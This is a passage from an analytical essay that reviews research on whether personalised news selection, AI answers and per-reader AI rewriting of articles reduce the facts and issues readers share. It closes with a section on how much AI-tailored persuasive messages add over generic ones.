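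The changes in what people saw were somewhat larger. Among the software-ranked articles, the section for Oslo news was the third most displayed without personalisation and the eighth with it. Some subscribers presumably had little interest in the capital and were glad to see less of it, but an Oslo story outside the hand-placed slots was less likely to reach as many of the paper's readers. The analysis leaves out the hand-placed stories, the part of the page that was still the same for everyone.

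### Audits of Google News

Researchers can measure overlap more directly by comparing what a service offers to different people. Haim, Graefe and Brosius did this for Google News in a 2018 study. They used artificial reader profiles with different interests and found that personalisation had only minor effects on the diversity of the news. In a 2019 study, Nechushtai and Lewis asked real people to search Google News for the main candidates in the 2016 American presidential election. People with different political leanings got very similar results, and most of the results came from a few large news organisations.

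These audits counted against the idea that Google was already giving each political camp its own news. They are now dated, since they describe how one service worked in the 2010s. They also measured only what Google offered, and two people shown the same list may still click on different stories.

### AI answers at The Washington Post

A more recent experiment measured both how widely each person read and how much readers had in common. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,561 people who used the search box on The Washington Post's website in October and early November 2024. Some got the usual list of articles, while others also got an AI-written answer above the list that summarised and cited up to five articles from the Post's archive. Because the AI answered the question each person typed, the experiment tested AI summaries rather than personalised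 selection.

The researchers sorted the archive into 58 topics and treated the 14 that reached the most readers as shared information. With AI answers, people received 69 per cent more shared information, and the proportion who received any rose from 37 to 55 per cent. Each person's reading also became broader. Its effective number of topics, the measure Camargo and colleagues used for political issues, rose from 4.6 to 5.6. Breadth and shared information increased together, which is a further reason to treat narrowness and overlap separately.

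However, 98 per cent of the increase in shared information came from counting an answer on the screen as something the person had consumed. When the researchers counted only the articles that people opened, the share reached by the 14 topics fell slightly, from 36.9 to 35.1 per cent. Each answer also counted as much as a whole article, though it was far shorter. The answers added 126 words per person, while people without them opened articles containing about 1,700 words on average. The total number of words shown to each person rose by 14 per cent, while the study's own measure of information rose by 82 per cent. Shared information still increases if each answer counts as only half an article, but the size of the increase depends heavily on such choices.

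The researchers measured how similar two people's mix of topics was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged this over all pairs. The average was 0.026 without AI answers and 0.068 with them. But a pair scored zero if either person had consumed nothing that the study could classify, which was much more common without answers. About 60 per cent of people without answers had consumed something classifiable, so both people had done so in only about 37 per cent of pairs. With answers, the figures were about 89 and 80 per cent. Among pairs where both people had, the average similarity works out at about 0.070 without answers and 0.086 with them, a rise of about a fifth, whereas the headline figures suggest that similarity more than doubled.

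In the experiment, readers' attention was less concentrated with AI answers. The ten most popular topics received 37 per cent of it, compared with 41 per cent without them. Two items picked at random, one from each of two readers, were therefore probably less likely to be on the same topic. Readers still ended up with more in common, because each of them received more items.

People can also share a topic without sharing any facts. Two people who read different articles about national politics, with no fact in common, would count as similar. Lee and colleagues inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited. They measured what appeared on the screen and did not test whether anyone read or understood it. Aftenposten and the German site likewise recorded only what people saw and clicked on. Tewksbury and Althaus asked people what they remembered, but they ran their experiments before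 newspapers had algorithms to test. The newer experiments therefore do not show whether personalised selection changed which facts readers of the same newspaper knew in common.

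## Did the wider public stop agreeing on which issues matter?

Readers who see different stories may still agree about the country's main problems, since they also watch television, talk to colleagues and notice prices. American pollsters have asked about those problems for decades, so their records start long before newspapers had websites.

### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important, regardless of what they think should be done about them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the idea in 1972. They argued that readers judge an issue's importance partly by how much coverage it gets and where the stories appear. For evidence, they asked roughly a hundred residents of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most during the 1968 presidential election. The answers closely matched the issues that local news emphasized,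 according to Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory*.

News coverage and public concern could also match because editors cover whatever their readers already worry about. Experiments avoid this problem by changing the news people see. In *Agenda Setting by News and by the Audience* (2022), Santia, Pingree and colleagues had people use a purpose-built news site for 12 days. They randomly varied how many real stories each person saw on three topics, and how highly a "trending" or "recommended" sidebar ranked stories on two others. Both changes affected which issues people thought important, whatever party they supported. However, when the sidebar emphasised stories about anti-Black racism, participants, especially Republicans, came to see a different issue, immigration, as more important.

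If everyone sees roughly the same issues emphasised, agenda-setting should bring people's priorities closer together. Rich and poor, or left and right, can then agree on what the problem is while disagreeing about the remedy. The worry is that personalisation could move priorities further apart by giving each reader a different emphasis.

### The "most important problem"

Gallup, the polling company, regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. McCombs and Jian-Hua Zhu analysed the answers from 1954 to 1994. According to Camargo and colleagues, they found that the answers had spread over more issues and that issues moved on and off the agenda faster. In *A Nation Fragmented* (2019), Edy and Meirick studied the years from 1975 to 2014 and concluded that Americans agreed less about their main problems than in the heyday of broadcast news. Edy and Meirick confirmed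 the growth in diversity but found little change in how fast issues came and went.

Wagner (2023), in *The effect of selective exposure on agenda diversity*, extended the series to 2020 and found that diversity was generally still rising. Wagner dates the start of the upward trend to the mid-to-late 1980s, later than McCombs and Zhu's account suggests. The leading issue in 1972 was defence, named by about 28 per cent of Americans, while in 2019 it was the way government operates, named by 15.6 per cent. The chance that two randomly chosen people would both name the top issue therefore fell from about 8 per cent to about 2 per cent.

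Comparing these two years probably makes the change look clearer than it was. The United States was at war in Vietnam in 1972, and no single event dominated 2019 in the same way. Even in 1972, 72 per cent of people named something other than the top issue.

In Britain, Camargo and colleagues found that the effective number of issues rose slowly from about 9 in 1993 to 11 or 12 in 2015. Their list had contained 16 issues since 1990, so a longer list does not explain the rise. In Germany the number rose from 9 in 2010 to around 12 in 2014, then fell steeply in 2015, when migration became the dominant issue. That fall reversed most of the apparent fragmentation since 2010.

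Part of the difficulty is that the question cannot separate how important an issue is from how much of a problem it is at the moment, as *Emotional Reactions and the Pulse of Public Opinion* (2010) points out. Someone may care about jobs as much as ever but stop mentioning them when unemployment is low. Varied answers can therefore mean that people have lost touch with one another's concerns, or just that there are no severe problems at the time.

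News outlets show a similar pattern. *How Media Storms and Topic Diversity Influence Agenda Fragmentation* (Gruszczynski, 2020) compared weekly coverage on the American broadcast networks and on liberal and conservative cable channels from 2007 to 2012. Their coverage became more alike when one or a few large issues dominated the news. When none did, each outlet returned to its favourite subjects. Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* offers a reason why a crisis would have this effect on the public too. The public agenda has limited room, so an issue that gains attention takes it from others.

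### The growth started too early

Personalised newspapers cannot have caused most of this change. McCombs and Zhu's data stop in 1994, when almost nobody could read a newspaper online and customised news meant faxed services such as First!. The New York Times did not recommend stories based on readers' profiles until about 2009. By then, the American agenda had been getting more diverse for at least twenty years.

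Cable television fits the dates better. CNN, the first 24-hour news channel, started in 1980, and Congress deregulated cable in 1984, shortly before the rise that Wagner describes. Brownell (2023), in *24/7 Politics*, argues that cable divided and distracted Americans by feeding their appetite for entertainment. Neuman (1991), in *The Future of the Mass Audience*, reported on a five-year study of whether new media would break up the mass audience, carried out in cooperation with planners at the television networks and large newspapers. The fear at the time was that specialised cable channels and on-demand electronic publishing would let people filter their news in advance.

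However, the match in dates is weak evidence that cable was the cause. Much else changed in the 1980s, and if McCombs and Zhu are right that diversity was growing from the 1950s, cable cannot explain the early growth. They credited rising education instead, reasoning that educated people take an interest in a wider range of issues. All of these explanations rest on comparing one national average with another, so almost anything that rose steadily over the period will appear to match.

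Personalisation could still have added to an existing trend after 2010, when recommendation systems became common. To find out, researchers have to compare people who get a lot of personalised news with people who get little.

### A Dutch survey and a German diary

In *Shrinking core?* (2016), Moeller, Trilling and colleagues surveyed 1,556 Dutch adults in October and November 2015. They asked each person to name the most important news event of the past week, then ranked the answers by how many people had given them over three days. They expected heavy users of personalised news to name either the most widely discussed event or a fairly obscure one, because sharing on social media can make a big story bigger, while recommendations can also lead people to small ones.

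Overall, 69 per cent of people named the top event of the day, and 17 per cent named one that ranked fifth or lower. People who got more of their news from personalised sources were more likely to name an obscure event and less likely to name the top one, so there was no sign that personalisation concentrated attention on a few stories. Newspaper readers and television viewers were more likely than others to name the top event.

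Younger and better-educated people used more personalised news, and they also tended to name less-discussed events. The link between using personalised news and naming such events was no longer statistically significant once Moeller and colleagues controlled for age and education. They conclude that the kind of person who uses personalised news, rather than the news itself, explains the difference.

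That is plausible, but the survey is too weak to settle it. It measured personalised news by asking people to estimate how much of their online news came through Facebook. The average was 19 per cent, but such estimates are rough. Age may predict how much personalised news someone sees better than their own estimate does. If so, adjusting for age would hide part of any real effect. Age, education and news use together explained only a small share of the differences between people.

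Moeller and colleagues ran their survey only once, so it can't show that the common core "is getting smaller", as they write at one point. Their figure of 69 per cent isn't comparable with the American polls, because it is much easier to agree on last week's biggest news event than on the country's biggest problem.

The German study *Common Core in Danger?* (2021) came closer to measuring what people had in common. For two weeks in 2016, 356 people kept a daily diary, naming the day's two most important political issues and where they had learned about each. The researchers looked at how many different issues each person named, how much they focused on the top issues, and how much their list overlapped with other people's. Comparing individuals avoids a problem with national averages, which can stay the same while groups' priorities diverge.

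Relying on social media made no difference to how closely people's lists of important issues matched. Among people at the political extremes, those who relied on news media had lists closer to everyone else's. The researchers infer that people at the extremes who don't follow the news risk losing touch with what concerns the rest of society. But those who still follow the news may have been less isolated to begin with. The diary study can't show which explanation is right, because participants chose their own sources.

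A Spanish study by Sílvia Majó-Vázquez supports the same conclusion. She surveyed 725 people and, with permission, tracked the online activity of about half of them. *Does Digital Media Diversity Weaken Public Consensus on the Important Societal Issues?* (Bruns, 2018) summarises her conference presentation, where she reported that an online news diet was associated with naming more issues, a more diverse set of issues, and more issues in common with other people. Breadth and common ground also increased together in the Washington Post's experiment with AI answers. The Spanish study excluded Catalans because the independence movement was so prominent in their answers. That was sensible for the analysis, but it removed the part of the country where the public agenda was most obviously different.

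All of this evidence dates from the mid-2010s, and the Dutch and German studies concern social media rather than newspapers' own recommendations. Moeller and colleagues described news personalisation as being at an early stage. The Washington Post experiment is more recent, but it did not ask readers which issues they thought important.

### One chosen story against one imposed story

Wagner tested for cause and effect in an experiment with 433 Americans on 18 February 2021. One group saw ten current Associated Press stories on different issues, each with a headline, a picture and a sentence or two of text, and picked the one they would most like to read. A second group saw a single story, about immigration, to imitate the broadcast era, when viewers could not choose the stories on the evening news. A control group saw no stories. Everyone then rated the importance of 15 issues.

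People who chose a story rated an average of 10.45 issues as important, compared with 9.66 for people who were given the immigration story. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time if the two treatments had the same effect. Wagner concludes that choosing one's news makes the agenda more diverse, and suggests that the effect may build up as people make such choices many times a day.

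Wagner counted how many issues each person thought important. Like the breadth of a person's reading, this count does not show how much people have in common. For example, two people who both rate all 15 issues as important agree completely, but each gets the highest possible score.

The control group's result also complicates Wagner's conclusion. Its members rated an average of 10.27 issues as important, which is statistically indistinguishable from the average in the group that chose a headline. Most of the gap between the choosing group and the immigration group therefore comes from the immigration group rating fewer issues as important, and even that group differed only marginally from the control group. Because the experiment imposed only one story, it cannot show whether the effect came from the lack of choice or from reading about immigration. Wagner takes the similarity between the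 choosing group and the control group as a sign that people already choose their news in daily life, but the two groups would also be similar if choosing a headline had no effect.

### More choice, less news, fewer local papers

Something other than personalisation may have started the trend. Edy and Meirick ask whether the public agenda has "fallen apart" because people paid less attention to the news, or been "driven apart" because the issues in the news changed.

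The established press does not seem to have divided the public over which issues matter by covering more of them. Tan and Weaver, in *Agenda Diversity and Agenda Setting From 1956 to 2004* (2012), found that the range of issues in the New York Times narrowed over that period. The match between the newspaper's ranking of issues and the public's averaged 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1, and showed no overall decline, though the Times had less influence when public concerns were more spread out.

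The remaining factor is the number of sources. Chaffee and Wilson (1977) noticed its importance in *Media Rich, Media Poor*, before cable news existed. They used an October 1973 survey in which people across Wisconsin named the most important problems facing the state, and calculated the entropy of the answers for each of 25 counties.

| Counties | Average entropy | Effective number of issues |
|---|---|---|
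| With competing or big-city newspapers | 3.82 bits | about 14 |
| With one daily newspaper | 3.49 bits | about 11 |
| With no daily newspaper | 3.44 bits | about 11 |

Chaffee and Wilson found that people's concerns were more diverse in places with more newspapers, both in Wisconsin and in a national survey from 1974. They could not adjust the Wisconsin figures for education, which was probably higher in the counties with more papers. They also had only a handful of respondents in many counties. Small samples tend to miss rarer answers, which lowers entropy, their measure of diversity. The counties without a newspaper were presumably among the least populated, so small samples may explain part of the difference. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, but the direction agrees with the later work on cable.

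The decline of local papers is a poor explanation for growing diversity, because this evidence suggests that a county that loses its competing papers should end up with fewer concerns. National diversity could still rise if each county narrowed to a different concern, but people without a local paper presumably get more of their news from national sources, which would make counties more alike. Residents of a town that loses its paper may well know less about the council's plans for the swimming pool, but national polls would hardly register that.

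Avoiding political news is harder to distinguish from choosing different news, because cable television makes both possible. Wagner gives the example of a businessperson in the 1960s who wanted the stock market report and had to watch the segment on Vietnam first. With enough channels, that person can find business news at any time, and somebody with no interest in either subject can watch a film instead. A poll would show only that neither of them still names the war as an important issue. The Dutch, German and Spanish results lean towards avoidance as the explanation, since in all three countries people who followed the news had more issues in common. People who follow no news probably name issues from their own lives, which differ more than front pages do.

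The best-supported causal claim, a narrow one from the experiments, is that what a news site emphasises, including what it ranks highly in a list of recommendations, changes which issues its users think important. More choice of media is a plausible cause of the long rise in diversity, but the evidence is correlational. Personalised selection did not start the rise, which began earlier. Whether it has added to the rise since is still open, because none of these studies randomly assigned people to personalised news or a common edition for months and then asked both groups what the country's main problems were.

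### Whose agenda was it?

Most of the recent studies treat a more diverse agenda as a loss, and so has this section so far. Wagner, for example, treats it as a warning about democracy. In 1977, Chaffee and Wilson used the same measure as a sign of democratic health. They argued that the founders of the American republic protected the press so that many voices would be heard, and that the press is doing its job when the people of a town worry about many different things. In their view, no individual has to hold the full range of concerns as long as the community does.

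The old common agenda also left issues out. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that when public discussion covers only a few issues, whoever selects them has a great deal of power, and nobody has to answer for what happens on the rest. This resembles Chander's complaint that mass media served the majority. It also isn't clear how common the agenda ever was. In *From Public to Publics*, a study of the United States and Israel, Cavari and Freedman (2019) point out that national totals hide differences in priorities between social groups. A high share for defence in 1972 could conceal a group that worried mostly about something else.

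The usual reply is that a government cannot respond to everything at once. If the public names many issues in similar numbers, legislators get no clear signal about which to deal with first, and Wagner fears that interest groups will decide for them. Wagner cites work by Edy and Meirick linking a more diverse agenda to a Congress that responds less well to public priorities. Meirick and Edy (2022), in *Beyond polarization and priming*, also found that Americans trusted the government less when the agenda was more diverse. It is unclear whether the diverse agenda lowered trust, since a government that leaves many problems unsolved would give people both more problems to name and less reason to trust it. Approval of Congress was higher when a diverse agenda was changing quickly than when the same problems stayed on it, which fits the idea that people mind problems going unsolved more than they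 mind having many of them.

A better reply starts from the position of the people who were left out. A group with a neglected grievance needs others to take it up, so it needs a place where everyone is paying attention. Getting an issue onto the evening news was difficult, but it put the issue in front of people who had no personal stake in it. On a personalised page, the same issue may reach everyone who already cares and hardly anyone else. Moeller and colleagues similarly argue that a democracy needs a common core of issues but should not be limited to it.

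This reply depends on where the extra diversity comes from. If more people now name housing or racism because those who suffer from them have finally been heard, the old agenda was too narrow and its decline is mostly good news. If answers are more scattered because many people have stopped following public affairs, neglected groups have gained nothing. Entropy rises in both cases, so the long series of polls cannot show which explanation is right unless the results are broken down by social group, as Cavari and Freedman call for.

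## What changes when a model rewrites the news for each reader?

Most systems so far have changed which articles people see without changing the articles themselves. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, point out that a publisher can now vary which articles each reader sees, how it packages them (with different headlines or pictures, for example), and the text itself. Generative AI has lowered the cost of changing the text enough for publishers to do it for each reader.

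Rewriting starts from a source report, usually written by a journalist. The system adds either a setting the reader has chosen, such as simpler language, or a profile it has inferred from past reading. A program turns this into an instruction for a language model, such as "Retell the council's vote in 150 words for a parent of young children without changing any facts." After the model writes the new version, a person or program should compare it with the source report before the parent sees it. An editor could read eight versions of every story, but not one for each subscriber, so programs have to do most of the checking.

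### What publishers offer and what readers say they want

By mid-2025 several newspapers were using AI to offer their stories in other forms. The Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) cites Sweden's Aftonbladet, which puts a short AI version above the full article, and Argentina's Clarín, which offers bullet points, key figures and a glossary. Britain's Independent runs a service of AI summaries that journalists oversee. The personalisation here is limited, since everyone who opens Aftonbladet's short version presumably gets the same text.

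Audio briefings are more personal. Yahoo's news app makes a six-to-eight-minute digest each weekday from the top stories in a user's three main categories, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches afternoon audio digest powered by AI* (2025). The Washington Post's AI podcast lets listeners choose the topics, hosts and length, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. In October 2026 the top news app in Argentina was a short personalised briefing that two 23-year-olds had built with AI from other people's journalism. Werdmuller's *Argentina's top news app was made by two 23 year olds using AI* (2026) notes that any newsroom could have made one from its own stories, but none did.

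Chatbots personalise news the most, because they write each answer for the person who asked. According to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), they combine access to news with interpretation and personalisation. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of the Reuters Institute's survey respondents used chatbots for news, mostly younger people who were already interested in it.

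In a Reuters Institute survey about ways of adapting news with AI, fewer than 30 per cent of respondents were interested in any single option. Summaries and translations were the most popular. Turning text into audio was among the least popular, although it topped publishers' plans for 2025. Adapting stories to different reading levels was the favourite in India and close to last in Finland, Norway and Japan. Some people feared that personalised selection would make them miss important stories.

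Interest was lower still among people who often avoid the news. Yet in Argentina, where 46 per cent of adults avoid the news, an audio briefing became the top news app the following year. People may be bad at predicting whether they will use a product they have never tried.

### A news app with sliders

The best evidence on what people do with rewritten news comes from *News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), an experiment for which economists built a phone app called TailorMadeTimes. The app took in about 112 Associated Press stories a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o models summarised each story in about 300 words to make the Regular version, then rewrote that summary in up to seven other versions: Liberal, Conservative, More Positive, More Negative, Entertaining, Less Complex and Facts Only. Readers picked a version with sliders, changing one quality at a time, and the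 app switched every article to that version without changing which stories it offered.

In February 2025, for example, the Associated Press reported that some Republican lawmakers objected to some of the Trump administration's cuts to government. The Conservative headline was "Republicans Balance Support for Trump Reforms with Local Concerns", and the Liberal one was "Trump's Government Reform Plan Faces Bipartisan Criticism for Overreach".

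A program in the app decided which versions suited each story, so that nobody could make a report of a death more entertaining. Moderation software then screened the finished texts, and research assistants compared versions with the original report. Chopra and colleagues also extracted the core facts from 59,092 versions and used software to match them against those in the Regular versions. About 96 per cent of the facts in the Regular versions appeared in the rewrites, and about 96 per cent of the facts in the rewrites appeared in the Regular versions. Changes of tone caused the most mismatches. The More Positive versions left out about 9 per cent of the Regular text's core facts, and about 8 per cent of the core facts in the More Negative versions had no match in the Regular text.

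In the main experiment, 3,478 Americans downloaded the app. About 750 of them could choose any version except Facts Only, and a similar number could choose Facts Only but neither of the political versions. The other 2,000 or so had no sliders. Each got one of the eight versions for every story and was not told that others existed. For the first ten days, everyone earned a dollar for each day they read at least three articles, whichever version they used. They then answered a survey, kept the app for another ten days without payment, and answered a second survey.

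People who could choose a slanted version still spent 37 per cent of their time on Regular, the default. Democrats spent 24 per cent of their time on Liberal and Republicans 25 per cent on Conservative. Hardly anyone used the sliders to see how a story looked from the other side. Readers who were offered Facts Only instead of the slanted versions spent 46 per cent of their time on it and only 18 per cent on Regular, with little difference between the parties.

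Nobody had to choose between Facts Only and the political versions, because no group had both. Still, the figures suggest that many people who used a slanted version would have been content with a plain one. People who thought the news was too conservative spent more time on the Liberal version, so some of them may have seen it as a correction. People may also have chosen Facts Only partly because the name is flattering.

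### Would one plain edition have done as well?

Being able to choose a version raised people's satisfaction with their news by 0.19 standard deviations in the Facts Only group and 0.09 in the group with political versions. This was mostly because some people who couldn't choose were given a version they disliked, such as More Negative or Entertaining. Those given Regular, Facts Only or Less Complex were not measurably less satisfied than people who could choose. A publisher could apparently get most of the benefit by giving everyone the same plain text.

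The More Negative version also shows why it matters how a system learns what readers want. People with sliders spent only 2 per cent of their time on it. Once the payments had stopped, people who could read only that version spent about as long in the app as those with Regular, while being less satisfied with their news. A system that inferred preferences from reading time would not have detected this dissatisfaction, whereas explicit personalisation let people turn the version off.

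Demand for the sliders was modest. In a separate test with 5,005 people, 9.6 per cent downloaded the app when Chopra and colleagues mentioned customisation and 6.8 per cent when they did not. Without payment, those who downloaded it spent about two minutes in it on the first day and much less after that. In the main experiment, people with sliders read no more than people without them once payments stopped. This is a poor result for publishers that want personalisation to keep people reading, even if it makes readers happier.

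### No change in polarisation or knowledge

Chopra and colleagues measured how much more coldly people felt towards the other party than towards their own, and how consistently they took one side on five issues, including immigration and gun control. The sliders changed neither measure. They also had no detectable effect on scores in a 15-question quiz about stories from the app, where people without sliders averaged 8 correct answers.

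These results are reassuring about the kind of rewriting the experiment tested. Every version reported the same events, and the people with sliders chose between labelled versions. An app that also hid stories, or slanted them without telling readers, might have different effects.

Exposure was also brief. Four minutes a day over the ten-day paid period comes to 40 minutes, of which the average Democrat spent about ten on Liberal versions. The slant was fairly mild, too. When 1,169 people compared rewritten articles with Regular ones, about 70 per cent could tell which was more liberal or conservative, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

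The comparison group was also split across eight versions, so the experiment mainly compared choosing a version with getting one at random. Chopra and colleagues found no effect on polarisation when they compared the sliders with each fixed version separately, but only about 250 people had each fixed version.

The quiz scores also don't measure whether people knew the same things. Two people who each get 8 of 15 questions right may share all eight correct answers or as few as one.

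### Twelve articles for five audiences

In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how rewriting affects shared facts. They first interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia. Journalists already adapt stories by hand, and many enjoy it. One had explained research on music and recovery from surgery using Taylor Swift as an example for younger listeners and Metallica for older ones. The interviewees were generally willing to let AI change a story's form, such as its length or tone, as long as people kept control of its meaning.

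Form and meaning are hard to separate, though. A producer at a German public broadcaster compared writing that people "opened" their shops with writing that they "could open their shops again". The second wording hints that something had kept the shops shut, perhaps an attack. A manager at another broadcaster doubted that journalists could read every line of a thousand versions.

Several interviewees feared that personalisation would make the public lose its shared information, but this was mostly a prediction. They worried less about their own AI tools, which can narrow a story before anyone rewrites it. One journalist asked an AI tool to research a subject she had covered before and got back only her own articles. Yu and colleagues also asked three AI systems about a German factory's groundwater permit, which an investigative newsroom had reported on. None gave the right figures until the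 researchers supplied the link.

For the rewriting test, Yu and colleagues took 12 published articles from Germany, Australia and China. Four language models adapted each one for five audiences: people aged 16 to 24, radio listeners over 65, intermediate language learners, readers in a small town, and specialists in the subject. Each model did this once with a basic instruction and once with an instruction to change only the form and keep the facts, attributions and degree of certainty, which produced 480 versions. A researcher and a journalist picked out 31 facts as essential to understanding the articles, two to four from each. Yu and colleagues then used software to judge which of these facts each version kept.

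No omission changed an article's main idea, but the rewritten versions kept only about 75 per cent of the essential facts. Instructing the models to preserve meaning helped by 3 to 9 percentage points. The newer models in this test still left out essential facts.

Yu and colleagues also compared every pair of versions of the same article, using the Jaccard distance. To interpret the results, it helps to know how far apart two versions would be if each dropped facts at random. If each keeps a share r of the facts, both keep r² of them and at least one keeps 2r − r². The expected distance is then

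1 − r² / (2r − r²) = 1 − r / (2 − r)

which is 0.4 when r is 0.75. The last column below applies this formula to each model's overall retention.

| Model | Essential facts kept, basic instruction | Essential facts kept, told to preserve meaning | Average distance between versions | Distance if facts were dropped at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 73% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 78% | 83% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
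| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 80% | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 72% | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The actual distances are about two thirds of the random ones, so the models tended to drop the same facts for everyone. This makes readers' versions more alike, but only because every version loses information. By a rough calculation from these averages, any two versions shared about two thirds of an article's essential facts. Two people who read the whole original article would both have seen all of them.

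### How much of the difference comes from tailoring?

Rewriting the news for each reader probably changes less than the figures suggest. The versions had to fit into 120 to 180 words (or 250 to 350 Chinese characters), and any text that short would have left out some facts. Chopra and colleagues found that about 96 per cent of core facts survived, partly because they compared each version with a summary of similar length rather than the full report. If a newspaper gave everyone the same short summary, it would also leave out facts, but all readers would miss the same ones.

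Language models can produce a different text each time, and Yu and colleagues did not have a model write for the same audience twice, so two versions for specialists might also have differed. The audiences whose versions were furthest apart varied by model. For Gemini they were language learners and specialists, at 0.323, which looks like an effect of the audience, since one group needs simple language and the other already knows the background. But the same pair was close to average for DeepSeek, and Qwen's largest gap, 0.410, was between young people and small-town readers. If tailoring explained most of the differences, which audiences get different facts would probably vary less from model to model.

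The software that judged the versions disagreed with human reviewers about 9 per cent of the time. If its mistakes were random, two versions with the same facts would still appear 0.16 apart. The real effect is probably smaller, because the software is likely to misjudge the same difficult facts in both versions, but it is still large compared with the average distance of about 0.24. Each article also has so few essential facts that a single mistake can change the distance between a pair of versions by 0.25 or more.

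Readers lose common ground whether a fact is left out deliberately or by accident. But accidental omissions do not push a whole group, such as young people or specialists, towards a particular view, as targeted persuasion would. They should also be easier to prevent, by checking each version against a short list of required facts.

### Two readers of the same story

One of the German articles was about turning vacant buildings into affordable housing. DeepSeek's version for young people gave the policy's aims but left out that safety requirements would stay in force. Its version for language learners included that fact. Suppose the article has three essential facts: vacant buildings will become homes, the homes are meant to be affordable, and the safety requirements still apply. The young reader gets the first two, and the language learner gets all three. They share two facts out of three,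 so the distance is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, about the same as Gemini's average for language learners and specialists.

The young reader and the language learner could discuss the policy for some time without noticing that they had read different versions of the article. If the young reader said people would be living in unsafe buildings, the language learner might reply that the article had ruled this out, and each would think the other had read carelessly.

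With personalised selection, someone who has not seen a story can say so. When a model rewrites the story for each reader, two people who know they have both read it will tend to assume that they know the same facts. A newspaper normally creates common knowledge this way, but here the assumption is false, and nothing in either text reveals it. A label like those in TailorMadeTimes would at least warn readers that other versions exist, although it would not tell them what their own version left out.

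### New headlines for climate sceptics

Rewriting can also bring people to the same facts. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025), in *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics' Engagement with Climate Science*, changed only the headlines of articles about climate science. They had Meta's Llama 3 write headlines that would not clash with the views of someone who thinks climate change is not happening. A headline that said aircraft turbulence was getting worse with climate change, and that studying birds could help, became "Birds May Hold the Key to Predicting Turbulent Skies".

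Many of the new headlines were unusable. The researchers started with 58 and dropped 11 that made no significant difference to how sceptics expected to react to the article. A professional fact-checker then rejected 19 of the remaining 47, or 40 per cent, as not accurate or relevant enough. The standard was deliberately strict, but the headlines were only about ten words long.

In the experiment, 2,000 Americans upvoted or downvoted science headlines in a mock social media feed and bookmarked some to read later. Sceptics upvoted climate stories 11 percentage points more often when they saw the rewritten headlines. They also bookmarked these stories 7 points more often, but with fewer than 500 sceptics, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

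Participants then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked, and their beliefs moved towards the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. Bago and colleagues found no detectable difference between people who had seen the original headlines and people who had seen the rewritten ones, so there is no evidence that the rewriting changed beliefs by itself. It could still change them indirectly by getting sceptics to read articles they would otherwise skip, but the experiment could not measure this because everyone was asked to read an article. Even the small shift may partly reflect participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

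A believer and a sceptic who click on different headlines can end up reading the same facts in the same article. Personalised headlines could therefore increase the overlap in what people read, while rewriting the article tends to reduce it. But the sceptics in Bago and colleagues' study had not asked for different headlines, and in two of four analyses the rewritten headlines made them relatively more likely to regret their bookmarks. The researchers also wanted to bring a particular group's beliefs closer to the scientific consensus, which makes their headlines more like tailored persuasion than ordinary editing.

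## How much more persuasive is an AI message written for one person?

Bago and colleagues wrote their climate headlines for one type of reader, the sceptic. A persuader with more information about each reader can have a model write a different message for each person. Teeny, who studies persuasion at Northwestern University, says in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* that AI has allowed "the industrialization of influence". Personalised messages are now cheap to make, but experiments conflict on whether they persuade people any better than one good message sent to everybody.

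### How a model tailors a message

The simplest way to personalise a message, as in news rewriting, is to put a profile of the person in the prompt, the model's instructions. If the campaign to save the swimming pool knows that a resident is 38, religious and has two small children, the model can work out which points to stress. People may supply these details themselves, or a persuader may infer them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) discusses a possible "manipulation machine" that would infer someone's personality from the texts they read. A news site with a recommendation system already keeps a record of what each person reads.

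A persuader can also train the model on data about earlier recipients. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) tests two ways of doing this. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on successful conversations, together with the attitudes, age, party and other details of the people in them, and learns to imitate what worked. The second uses a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how persuasive a given reply will be to a given person. The chatbot drafts at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the system sends the one predicted to be most persuasive.

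A chatbot can also adjust during the conversation, even without a profile. If the resident answers that the pool loses money, the next message can address the council's budget. This complicates the experiments, because a chatbot given no information about someone at the start may have a good deal after a few turns.

### Total effect and tailoring gain

A good test needs at least three randomly assigned groups: a control group that gets no persuasive message, one that gets a generic message, and one that gets tailored messages. Suppose everyone then rates their support for the pool from 0 to 100, and the averages are 40, 48 and 48.5. The generic message moved opinion by 8 points and the tailored messages moved it by 8.5, so tailoring added 0.5. Without the generic group, researchers would see only the 8.5-point effect and could not tell how much of it came from the personal data.

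Tailoring can only help if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose half of the residents are parents, half are shopkeepers, and the campaign has two arguments:

| Argument | Effect on parents | Effect on shopkeepers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children will lose their swimming lessons | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Shops near the pool will lose customers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

If everyone gets the argument about lessons, the average effect is 8 points. If each group gets the argument that suits it, the effects are 9 and 8, which average 8.5. If someone mixes up the two lists, the effects are 6 and 7, which average 6.5. In this example, compared with sending everyone the argument about lessons, correct profiles raise the average by only 0.5 points and wrong ones lower it by 1.5, so a campaign with a quarter of its profiles wrong would do no better than one that didn't use profiles.

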